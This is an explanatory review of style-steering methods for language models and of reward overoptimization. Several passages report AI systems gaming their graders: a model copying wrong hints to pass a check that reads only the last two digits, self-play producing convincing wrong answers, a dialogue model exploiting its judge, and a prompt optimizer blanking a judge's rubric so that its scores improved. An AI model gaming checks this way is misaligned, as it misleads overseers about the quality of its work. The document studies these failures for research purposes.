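While the generator writes, a small model uses the text so far to predict the embedding of the finished text. As in FUDGE, the software raises the probability of words that should bring the text closer to the target. After the draft is complete, the software hides two tokens at a time, has another model fill the gap, and scores the new version for fluency and closeness to the target. It accepts most changes that improve the combined score and occasionally one that doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck. For a 20-token comment, the software tries 1,600 changes and keeps the best version.

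The researchers used two embeddings to test the method on 800 Reddit users. One has the same design as the embedding that guided the writing. The other is independent and was trained on different data to be less sensitive to topic. The last column shows how far the perplexity of each method's output was from that of the users' own comments.

| Text compared with the user's comments | Similar embedding | Independent embedding | Difference in perplexity |
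|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's comments | 0.660 | 0.435 | |
| GPT-4, with the comments in its prompt | 0.767 | 0.637 | 47% |
| GPT-4, revised by StyleMC | 0.838 | 0.736 | 40% |
| StyleMC | 0.849 | 0.762 | 322% |
| The user's other comments | 0.852 | 0.864 | |

StyleMC covers 98 percent of the distance from a stranger's style to the user's when measured with the similar embedding, but only 76 percent when measured with the independent one. The higher figure therefore probably reflects, in part, the particular embedding StyleMC was optimizing. Both percentages are approximate because the stranger's scores come from a related experiment with fewer authors.

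StyleMC still beat GPT-4 on both embeddings, but GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because its prompt included only the first 32 tokens of each comment. StyleMC's drafts were also much less natural by the perplexity measure, and revising GPT-4's drafts gave a better balance of style and naturalness. Khan and colleagues did not use human readers because they considered such fine differences too hard for people to judge.

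The method can also rewrite existing text, but there was a trade-off between matching the style and preserving the meaning. When the researchers removed the requirement to preserve meaning, the style score rose from 0.768 to 0.831, but similarity in meaning fell from 0.968 to 0.501. One rewrite added "Ahhh, bloody heck" to a comment about global warming to match a user of an Australian forum. None of the three sample comments printed beside it contains anything similar, so the software may have learned more about the user's country than about the user's own style.

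### The Mark Twain experiment

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* uses a similar style score in training. The goal was to make an 8-billion-parameter model write 1,500-word stories in the style of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

The researchers built their grader from an ordinary sentence embedding that could barely tell authors apart. Its similarity scores averaged 0.480 for passages by the same author and 0.477 for passages by different authors. For training data, they took 161 books by 84 authors and had a language model rewrite between 10 and 80 percent of the sentences in each passage. They trained the embedding to give different-author pairs a similarity of zero, and to give same-author pairs a lower similarity the more of a passage the model had rewritten. After training, the average was 0.63 for same-author pairs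 and 0.05 for different-author pairs.

Another embedding separated authors even more sharply, but in pilot runs the generator's stories rarely earned a reward above 0.2. Almost every story failed, so the generator had little to learn from. The researchers chose the more lenient grader because it gave some reward to partial imitations.

The reward had three parts:

- **Style (60 percent).** The similarity to passages from *Huckleberry Finn*, rescaled so that the different-author average scores 0.05 and the same-author average scores 0.95.
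- **Content (30 percent).** A small LLM judge's rating of coherence, character development and readability, from 1 to 4, divided by 4.
- **Completeness (10 percent).** The share of the 1,500 words that the model wrote, cut in half if the story stopped in the middle of a sentence.

The model learned general storytelling from machine-written stories before GRPO training. The GRPO prompts asked for first-person stories in Twain's style with vernacular speech, such as one about a lighthouse keeper in a storm, and the model wrote at least 16 stories for each prompt. A weaker KL penalty produced higher rewards but less stable training. The researchers saw the model begin to exploit the grader when β, the weight of the KL penalty, fell below 0.04, yet they used 0.035 in the final run, with a lower learning rate.

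They then gave the trained model and five others the same ten prompts and scored one story for each.

| Model | Style | Content | Completeness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 0.628 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.510 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 0.633 |

The other four, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had style scores between 0.306 and 0.450.

The style score of 0.628 is on a rescaled measure. The embedding's same-author average is the same number before rescaling, but it would score 0.95 on this measure. A story that scores 0.628 is about 59 percent of the way from the different-author average to the same-author average, and a story with GPT-4o's score is 51 percent of the way. With only ten stories per model and a standard deviation of 0.336 in the trained model's scores, its lead of 0.118 over GPT-4o could easily have arisen by chance.

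A more serious problem is that the Twain study used the same authorship-verification embedding for both the reward and the evaluation, so only the trained model had been optimized for the test. Khan and colleagues' results show how much a score can fall under an independent embedding, but the Twain study didn't use an independent embedding or human readers.

The content reward may have contributed very little. In the final test, it gave 0.75 to every story by the trained model. If the scores were as uniform during training, they had no effect, because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. The paper reports that the judge often failed to recognize content relevant to the prompt.

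According to the paper, the main remaining weakness is narrative completeness. The score would be about 0.75 if half the stories ended properly and half reached full length but stopped mid-sentence. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the stories resolved their plots, because the measure checks only length and the last sentence.

### Writing the style down

An embedding can tell an editor that a draft is too far from her style, but it can't tell her why. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, had a language model describe the style in words. Their method, SP-Refine, takes four calls to the model:

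1. Read four of the user's past texts and fill in a profile with 28 entries, covering features such as hedging, sentence length and ways of opening a paragraph. Most entries give a pattern, quotations that support it and habits to avoid.
2. Write a draft from the four texts and the task, without the profile.
3. Revise the draft to fit the profile and the samples, then score it on five aspects of style.
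4. Revise it again, fixing the aspects with the lowest scores.

The researchers tested the method on research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. In 25 of 27 comparisons, its output shared more wording with the user's real text than output from a model that was only shown the same samples. The average gain was 10.2 percent.

An LLM judge also compared each result with the real text and rated its style from 1 to 5. The table averages these ratings over the three models. In the "silent analysis" version, the model is given a single prompt to work out the user's style without writing it down, draft the text and check the draft against the samples.

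| Writing | No samples | Samples | Samples and silent analysis | Profile only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| Reviews | 1.98 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.48 | 2.40 |
| Reddit posts | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 2.12 | 2.20 |

Most of the improvement comes from the single prompt, which takes far less computation than the full method. Writing from the profile without the samples produced less shared wording than the full method in all 27 comparisons. This approach did best on the style of reviews, mainly because the models followed the profile's explicit formatting rules. A written profile could therefore be useful for a house style, where formatting matters, even if it adds little elsewhere.

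GPT-5.4-nano, one of the three models that generated the texts, also judged them, and no people rated them. But the profiles can be checked by hand. From four of one researcher's abstracts, the model predicted that a fifth would contain the phrase "is carried out using" and average 24 words per sentence. The fifth abstract contained the phrase and averaged 25.5 words per sentence. The profile also included an instruction to avoid personal pronouns, but the researcher wrote "we propose". Writers sometimes depart from their own habits, which limits how closely any profile can predict their next text.

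Patel and colleagues also gave the model the user's real text during revision, to test how much better the revisions could get. Two of the three models then came much closer to that text, partly by copying. The prompt told the model not to copy phrases, but 57 percent of DeepSeek's abstracts shared with the real abstract a run of eight words that appeared in neither the task nor the samples. The figure was 13 percent for the silent-analysis drafts, which the model wrote without access to the real abstract. The matches in those drafts may be stock academic phrases, or the model's training data may have included some of the published abstracts.

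### When writers edit the draft themselves

A writer's own edits are a useful comparison for all these methods, because the writer knows the target style better than any grader. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit machine-written drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis.

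Each participant supplied a few invented details, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words. The participant then spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like their own writing. Participants also wrote other texts by themselves, and the study used a style embedding to compare the results.

Participants' edits moved the drafts toward their own writing by 0.55 standard deviations and away from machine text by 0.41. The drafts moved closer to their editors' styles than to other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make them sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to machine text than to the participant's own writing. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than their own editor's unassisted writing.

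The participants didn't notice this gap. They rated the texts they had edited and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. For the edited texts, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the embedding's scores. Asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the machine's draft unchanged.

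Either the participants missed traces of the machine's style, or the embedding measured features they didn't care about. Their edits suggest that personal style can depend on very small choices. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another changed "assistance" to "help". Some participants cut flowery language, but others added their own clichés. Typos and unusual punctuation also brought texts closer to their editors' unassisted writing, so a grader that rewards polished prose could remove part of what makes a text personal.

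The embedding may have underestimated the match because it had only two unassisted texts per person to compare against, and these came from different tasks. An apology might be compared with wedding vows, for example. Baumler and colleagues also point out that nobody showed the texts to the people who would receive them. A bride might notice a sentence her partner would never say, even if her partner thought it sounded fine.

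### Sample size, genre and fame

More writing samples help some methods more than others. Khan and colleagues found that imitation improved as the number of comments rose from about 5 to 30. In Wang and colleagues' study, adding samples to the prompt made little difference. One likely explanation is that each extra comment makes the average embedding more accurate, while a prompted model may not use the extra samples.

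Very short texts are hard to imitate and to judge. In Jangra and colleagues' study, the Reddit posts averaged 38 words, and the sample used for comparison had about 90. When one of two machine-written versions came from a model that had seen the sample, even the best combination of metrics identified that version only 54 percent of the time.

The choice of samples also matters. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the four past texts most relevant to the task led to better style ratings than four random texts by the same user. This held in all nine combinations of model and genre, but the average gain was only 0.11 points. An editor who wants a paragraph about a road closure would therefore do well to include earlier paragraphs about closures, and to check the output for copied details, since relevant samples contain more that the generator could reuse.

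Genre can make an imitation look better than it is. Even when the model had no writing samples, abstracts received a style rating of 2.96, higher than reviews or Reddit posts received with any method. Researchers follow shared conventions, so a generic abstract already resembles what most of them write. Similarly, company emails were difficult for the metrics because colleagues wrote so much alike. People's styles differ more in informal genres, but Jangra and colleagues found that models often missed distinguishing features such as ellipses, odd capitalization and niche slang.

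Results for everyday authors vary widely with the test. Most imitations failed the same-author tests used by Wang and colleagues and by Gupta and Ishihara, but the LLM judge in the TICL study chose Claude's imitations over journalists' real articles more often than not. That judge picked which of two texts was closer to the target style, whereas same-author tests assess whether the same person wrote two texts.

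Famous authors are easier to imitate because their work, and what others wrote about them, is probably in the models' training data. GPT-4o's output moved about half the distance to Twain's style when the prompt named him and described his narrator but included no sample of his prose. Naming the newsletter editor in a prompt would give the model no information about the editor's style.

When a test checks for a literary author's style, the number of other authors it includes matters. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sentences by five novelists, each tagged with its author. Given only a tag, the model could write new sentences in that author's style. In an informal review, the researchers took "had got" in one sentence as a sign of Charles Dickens, since Americans usually write "had gotten". That helps to distinguish Dickens from Mark Twain, but it would also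 fit Jane Austen and most other British novelists.

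## Why can scores keep rising when the writing gets worse?

A steering loop searches for text that scores highly, and good writing is only one way to score highly. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories, the grader's score kept rising after the stories began to do worse on an outside benchmark. Researchers call this overoptimization, which means continuing to optimize a proxy after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. They call it reward hacking when a generator raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task any better.

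There are four main causes. The loop may pick drafts that the grader overrated by chance. It may push a feature to extremes that the reference set doesn't cover. The grader may have learned features that accompany good style without causing it. Or the generator may find a flaw in the grader and keep exploiting it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss the same four, taken from a 2018 taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. Some of these causes only make a draft worse than its score suggests, but others can make it worse than the generator's unsteered writing.

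### Picking drafts by luck

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

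The winning draft isn't 2.5 points better than an ordinary one, because it won partly through an error in its favor. Gao and colleagues show that the gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The variances are equal here, so quality rises by about 1.25. A perfect grader would have raised it by 1.77.

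A noisier grader picks worse drafts but gives them higher scores. If the error's standard deviation is 2, picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raises the score by 3.95 but quality by only 0.79. An editor who compared two graders by the scores of their winning drafts would therefore choose the noisier one.

Still, under these assumptions, generating more drafts always improves quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would raise the score by 4.6 and quality by 2.3. Luck can therefore explain why a high-scoring draft is worse than its score suggests, but not why the writing gets worse as scores rise.

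### Rare errors that are very large

If a grader's errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are almost impossible. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a grader measures quality perfectly except in one draft out of 1,000, where some chance combination of words earns a bonus. The bonuses are unrelated to quality and range from hundreds of points to millions. Whenever a batch contains such drafts, the one with the largest bonus gets the highest score, even though its quality is only average.

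| Drafts | Chance of at least one bonus | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

When best-of-n chooses from 10,000 drafts, the highest-scoring draft is no better than one picked at random, although its score is enormous. Compressing all the scores to between 0 and 1 wouldn't change the table, because best-of-n uses only their order.

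Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the minimum score for keeping a text rises without limit, the average quality of the kept texts then falls back to that of unselected texts. This happens because extreme errors are far more common than extreme quality, so nearly all the texts with the highest scores got them through error.

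With light-tailed, independent error, the opposite happens. Quality keeps rising as long as the generator can produce ever better texts.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none more than about two points above the average, and the Llama model would almost never have written the highest-scoring one. The graders they tested therefore looked light-tailed, but the theory's reassuring result also requires errors that are independent of quality, and they concede that real errors probably aren't.

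### Beyond the reference set

A grader that is accurate on its training texts can still be wrong about more extreme ones. Suppose the newsletter editor's approved paragraphs contain one or two contractions each, and her rejected ones contain none. Her grader learns to reward contractions, which is correct for those 80 paragraphs. A generator optimized against it might write, "The library'll reopen Monday, but the children's room'll stay shut till it's June." None of the 80 paragraphs has that many contractions, so the grader couldn't learn from them that adding more eventually stops helping.

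Gao and colleagues explain answer length the same way. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a grader may learn to always score longer answers higher. They had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) measured how quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Thousands of human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained smaller graders on the labels. They then steered a generator with each small grader, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

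The small grader's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the unsteered generator:

Best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, d = α/β.

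Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak then comes at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 drafts. The whole gain is lost at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion drafts. With these invented values, an editor who generates 16 drafts at a time stays well short of the peak. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit on divergence, because each update starts from an already altered model.

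Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger graders and more training data both reduced the decline. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. That threshold probably doesn't apply to newer models or to matched pairs, because Chakrabarty and colleagues built a useful grader from 1,000 edited paragraphs.

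The paper attributes most of the decline to extreme outputs outside the training data, but the experiments didn't test each cause separately. The gold model also supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If people would have disagreed with it, quality as they judge it could have started falling sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs with no separate grader. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

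The 2022 study found no simple rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the grader and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of K and ln M sets the limit. Once K exceeds ln M, further steering brings no gain and risks overoptimization. Adding data raises the limit slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the limit by only 41 percent.

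Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a simple model in which the generator chooses among independent drafts whose quality follows a bell curve. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. The rule gives only proportions, so an editor can't calculate a safe number of drafts from it.

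A flawed grader doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a grader that overrates every draft by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The paper also cites research in which quality rose steadily, fell from the start, or fell and then recovered. The result depends on whether the grader's mistakes favor the kinds of text that the loop can produce.

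### Features that only accompany good style

Suppose the editor writes her best paragraphs after visiting a place, and those paragraphs tend to name the street. A grader trained on her choices may learn to favor street names. The generator can then raise its score by adding "on Mill Street" to every item, without including the other things she noticed on her visit. Unlike the pile of contractions, this can happen even when street names appear at an ordinary rate.

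Wahi reports a case from a working system that used an LLM judge to assess explanations of defects. An automatic search revised the system's instructions, and one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Sound explanations often use the right vocabulary, but poor ones can use it just as easily. This is a single case from Wahi's own work, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

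*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing against a grader that compresses many human standards into one number. It argues that the number captures easily measured traits, such as length and deference, better than other traits. Wahi disagrees, arguing that a single number can rank texts perfectly for a particular task, and that harm requires both missing information and an optimizer that can exploit the gap. Wahi is right in principle, but an editor with 80 labeled paragraphs is very unlikely to build a grader with no gaps.

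### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a style reward that went wrong in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't consider the increases alarming and didn't pursue them further at the time.

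Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. It came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

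The instruction explained some of this, but the habit had also been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness, and creature metaphors are one way of being playful, so the reward may have been trained to score them as a sign of playfulness.

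OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses for every response, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others. OpenAI also reused some generated texts as examples for later fine-tuning. Texts with goblins taught the next model to write about goblins, whatever personality the user had chosen. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many more goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

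OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

All these figures come from OpenAI's own data, which outsiders can't check. The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, not a measure of how large the reward's preference was in each. The evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting is indirect, because the company compared trends during training rather than retraining a model without the reward. Even so, the clustering, the audit and the fine-tuning data all support the same conclusion.

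### Finding the grader's flaws

A generator can exploit a grader without understanding it, because training that keeps reinforcing whatever scores well can turn an accidental success into a habit. Length inflation with Writing-Zero's scalar grader and the high marks that LLM judges gave to literary nonsense show what an exploitable flaw might look like in prose, but people can always argue about whether the result is worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) avoids that argument by using a task with exactly one right answer.

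In one experiment, a model had to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer using a table of rules. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and a mistake in the first ten, so the model could pass the check by copying a wrong answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that would fail the check. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds and tested it on new problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

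| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Answers that were correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The results moved in the same directions in all five runs. With a different fine-tuning mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5 to 98.8 percent and correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent.

Copied hints can replace correct answers during training even though both earn the same reward, because whichever is more common gets reinforced more often. Suppose that, of eight answers to a prompt, three copy the hint, two are correct and three fail the check. GRPO gives all five accepted answers the same positive advantage, so copying is reinforced three times and the right method only twice. Copying then becomes slightly more common in the next round and gets an even larger share of the reinforcement. The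 changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make copying more or less likely, which would speed up or slow down this process.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined throughout. A small flaw in the grader may therefore do no harm as long as the generator seldom uses it.

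The experiment made cheating unusually easy, since every prompt contained the shortcut and the researchers had taught the model to use it. It proves that scores can rise while quality collapses, but not that this happens often. The newsletter could have a similar problem. If a fact-checker compares only a paragraph's last sentence with the notes, training rewards a fully accurate paragraph and one whose only accurate sentence is the last equally, and the editor can't tell from the scores alone which kind she is getting.

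LLM judges can have a similar weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges that had no reference answer. Such a judge tends to measure how plausible an answer looks, and a model trained by self-play learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. The judge's false-positive rate was 71.9 percent, but it fell to 1.2 percent when the judge had to commit to its own answer first, so it could have caught most of these mistakes.

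### An author and a judge with the same blind spots

A generator can exploit a grader without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise essays using advice from a judge, which was the same model with a different prompt. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested changes. The author then revised the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Both had the same rubric, with sample essays and scores. The researchers also varied whether each role could see one previous round or three. The four combinations produced 92 series of essays, or 460 revisions, for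 each model.

For comparison, 23 people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric, with three raters per essay. They saw one essay at a time, without the exchange that had produced it, and nobody rated two essays from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation improved steadily according to both, but the human scores for depth, detail and style leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

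A general bias toward its own prose can't explain why GPT-3.5 gave inflated scores. Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to another copy of the judge, with the same rubric but without the earlier drafts and advice, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

The gap between the judge's scores and people's was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of past rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This counts against the idea that the original judge was rewarding the author for following its suggestions, because a judge with a longer history would then have been too generous regardless of what the author could see.

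Pan and colleagues suggest that shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. As the exchange grows, the short instruction that assigns each copy its role makes up less of its input. The two copies then process nearly the same text with the same weights, so the author tends to make the mistakes that the judge misses. A judge without the history has the same weights but, like the human raters, receives different text from the author, so its errors no longer match the author's.

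The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. With only 23 essays in each combination, a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models and human raters. GPT-4's smaller gap suggests that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend. PerFine's critic, a newer model than either, approved a restaurant review containing complaints that its supposed author had never made.

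### When every text passes and all sound alike

A generator can lose variety without any single text getting worse. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming, but the habit became hard to miss only across many answers. A grader that scores one draft at a time cannot detect this repetition.

Suppose the newsletter's generator begins each paragraph with a day, a place or a person, and the grader scores days slightly higher. All three openings score above 0.8, the editor's passing mark. The table uses the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, with β set to 0.035, as in the Mark Twain experiment.

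| Opening | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.95 | 40% | 89% |
| Place | 0.88 | 35% | 10% |
| Person | 0.81 | 25% | 1% |

The average score rises from 0.89 to 0.94. The chance that two paragraphs open the same way rises from 35 to 79 percent, although the editor would have accepted any of the three openings. If she approves the paragraphs one at a time, readers who get ten of them in one issue would probably notice the repetition before she did.

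Choosing among drafts can have the same effect. If a grader scores each draft by how close it is to the average of the approved paragraphs, best-of-16 would pick the most average draft every week. But the editor's own paragraphs differ from one another, and some of her best may be far from that average.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this loss of variety. Paech and colleagues found that DPO training against overused phrases reduced their model's variety as well as its quality. Baumler and colleagues found that machine drafts edited by people were still more alike than the same people's unassisted writing. In the extreme form, called mode collapse, a model keeps returning to a few outputs. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, a reading list on the essayist Gwern's website, includes a 2025 piece on why different models give nearly identical answers.

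None of these measurements tracks a generator's range as it is trained toward one writer's style and compares that range with the writer's own. OpenAI's counts do track a habit across successive models, but they cover only a few words. An editor could roughly compare a generator's range with her own by measuring how similar 40 generated paragraphs are to one another and doing the same with 40 paragraphs she wrote.

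## What limits the damage, and how would one notice it?

An operator can stop a loop early, restrict what it may produce, or use better graders. Each safeguard works against some causes of overoptimization but not others. Most of the tests used medical answers, conversation or code, probably because undeserved high scores are easier to demonstrate there than in matters of style.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

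If quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. This works best against failures that grow as the text moves away from the reference set, like the pile of contractions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that quality can start to fall before the grader's score levels off, so a stopping rule needs a measure of quality that the loop doesn't optimize.

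In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions while GPT-4o-mini graded its answers against a rubric. On an outside medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end. Scores from a panel of three stronger judges did show when to stop training, but running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive.

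Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have the model write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric and stops shrinking when useful learning stops. In all four main runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Nobody seems to have tried it on style.

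An operator with the budget for a second judge can track the gap between the two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another model family. The warning sign is a growing gap, since a constant one may only mean that one judge gives higher scores overall.

A KL penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and studies conflict on whether that is enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking when models were trained against small judges on general requests, and that larger judges only delayed it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reported that a KL penalty did prevent the worst exploitation of a small judge on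 school math problems. However, that judge was given the correct answers, and a judge of style has no correct answer to check against.

A KL limit also treats good and bad changes of the same size alike. In the newsletter example, training raised the share of paragraphs that open with a day from 40 to 89 percent. The KL divergence of that change in openings is just over 0.5 nats, less than the 0.64 nats that can result from choosing the best of four drafts. A limit loose enough to allow best-of-4 would therefore allow the monotonous openings too.

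### Minimum standards and fixed rules

A weighted reward lets a gain in style offset a loss of accuracy, which a floor, or minimum standard, prevents. If the newsletter's loop rejects every draft that adds a fact, a draft with the invented story time fails whatever its style score. The editor could set separate floors for meaning and fluency and allow only paragraphs of 15 to 60 words. Such limits work against extremes and against flaws that somebody has already noticed.

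Safeguards work less well against flaws that nobody has noticed. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversation. Another copy of the model judged how well each prediction matched the real reply in meaning and information. The judge's scores rose throughout training. But when two people compared 100 of the trained model's replies with the real ones, the model won none, down from a win rate of 36.5 percent before training.

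The trained model wrote very long replies, asked needless questions, repeated recent lines word for word and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward term for length stopped some of these exploits, but others appeared. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers considered too expensive to use in training. They don't report how much less. Ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies, without a judge, reached a win rate of 47 percent.

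Standards also tend to list what a text should contain but not what it should leave out. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something. They trained another model with a stronger grader, then asked three leading models to compare its medical answers with the untrained model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but their conciseness score had fallen by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale.

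Scripts work well as minimum checks because persuasive writing has no effect on them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for such checks after several months of running systems in which one model rewrites a prompt and another judges the result. In an early version of a system for rating code quality, the rewriting model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. On average, a 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

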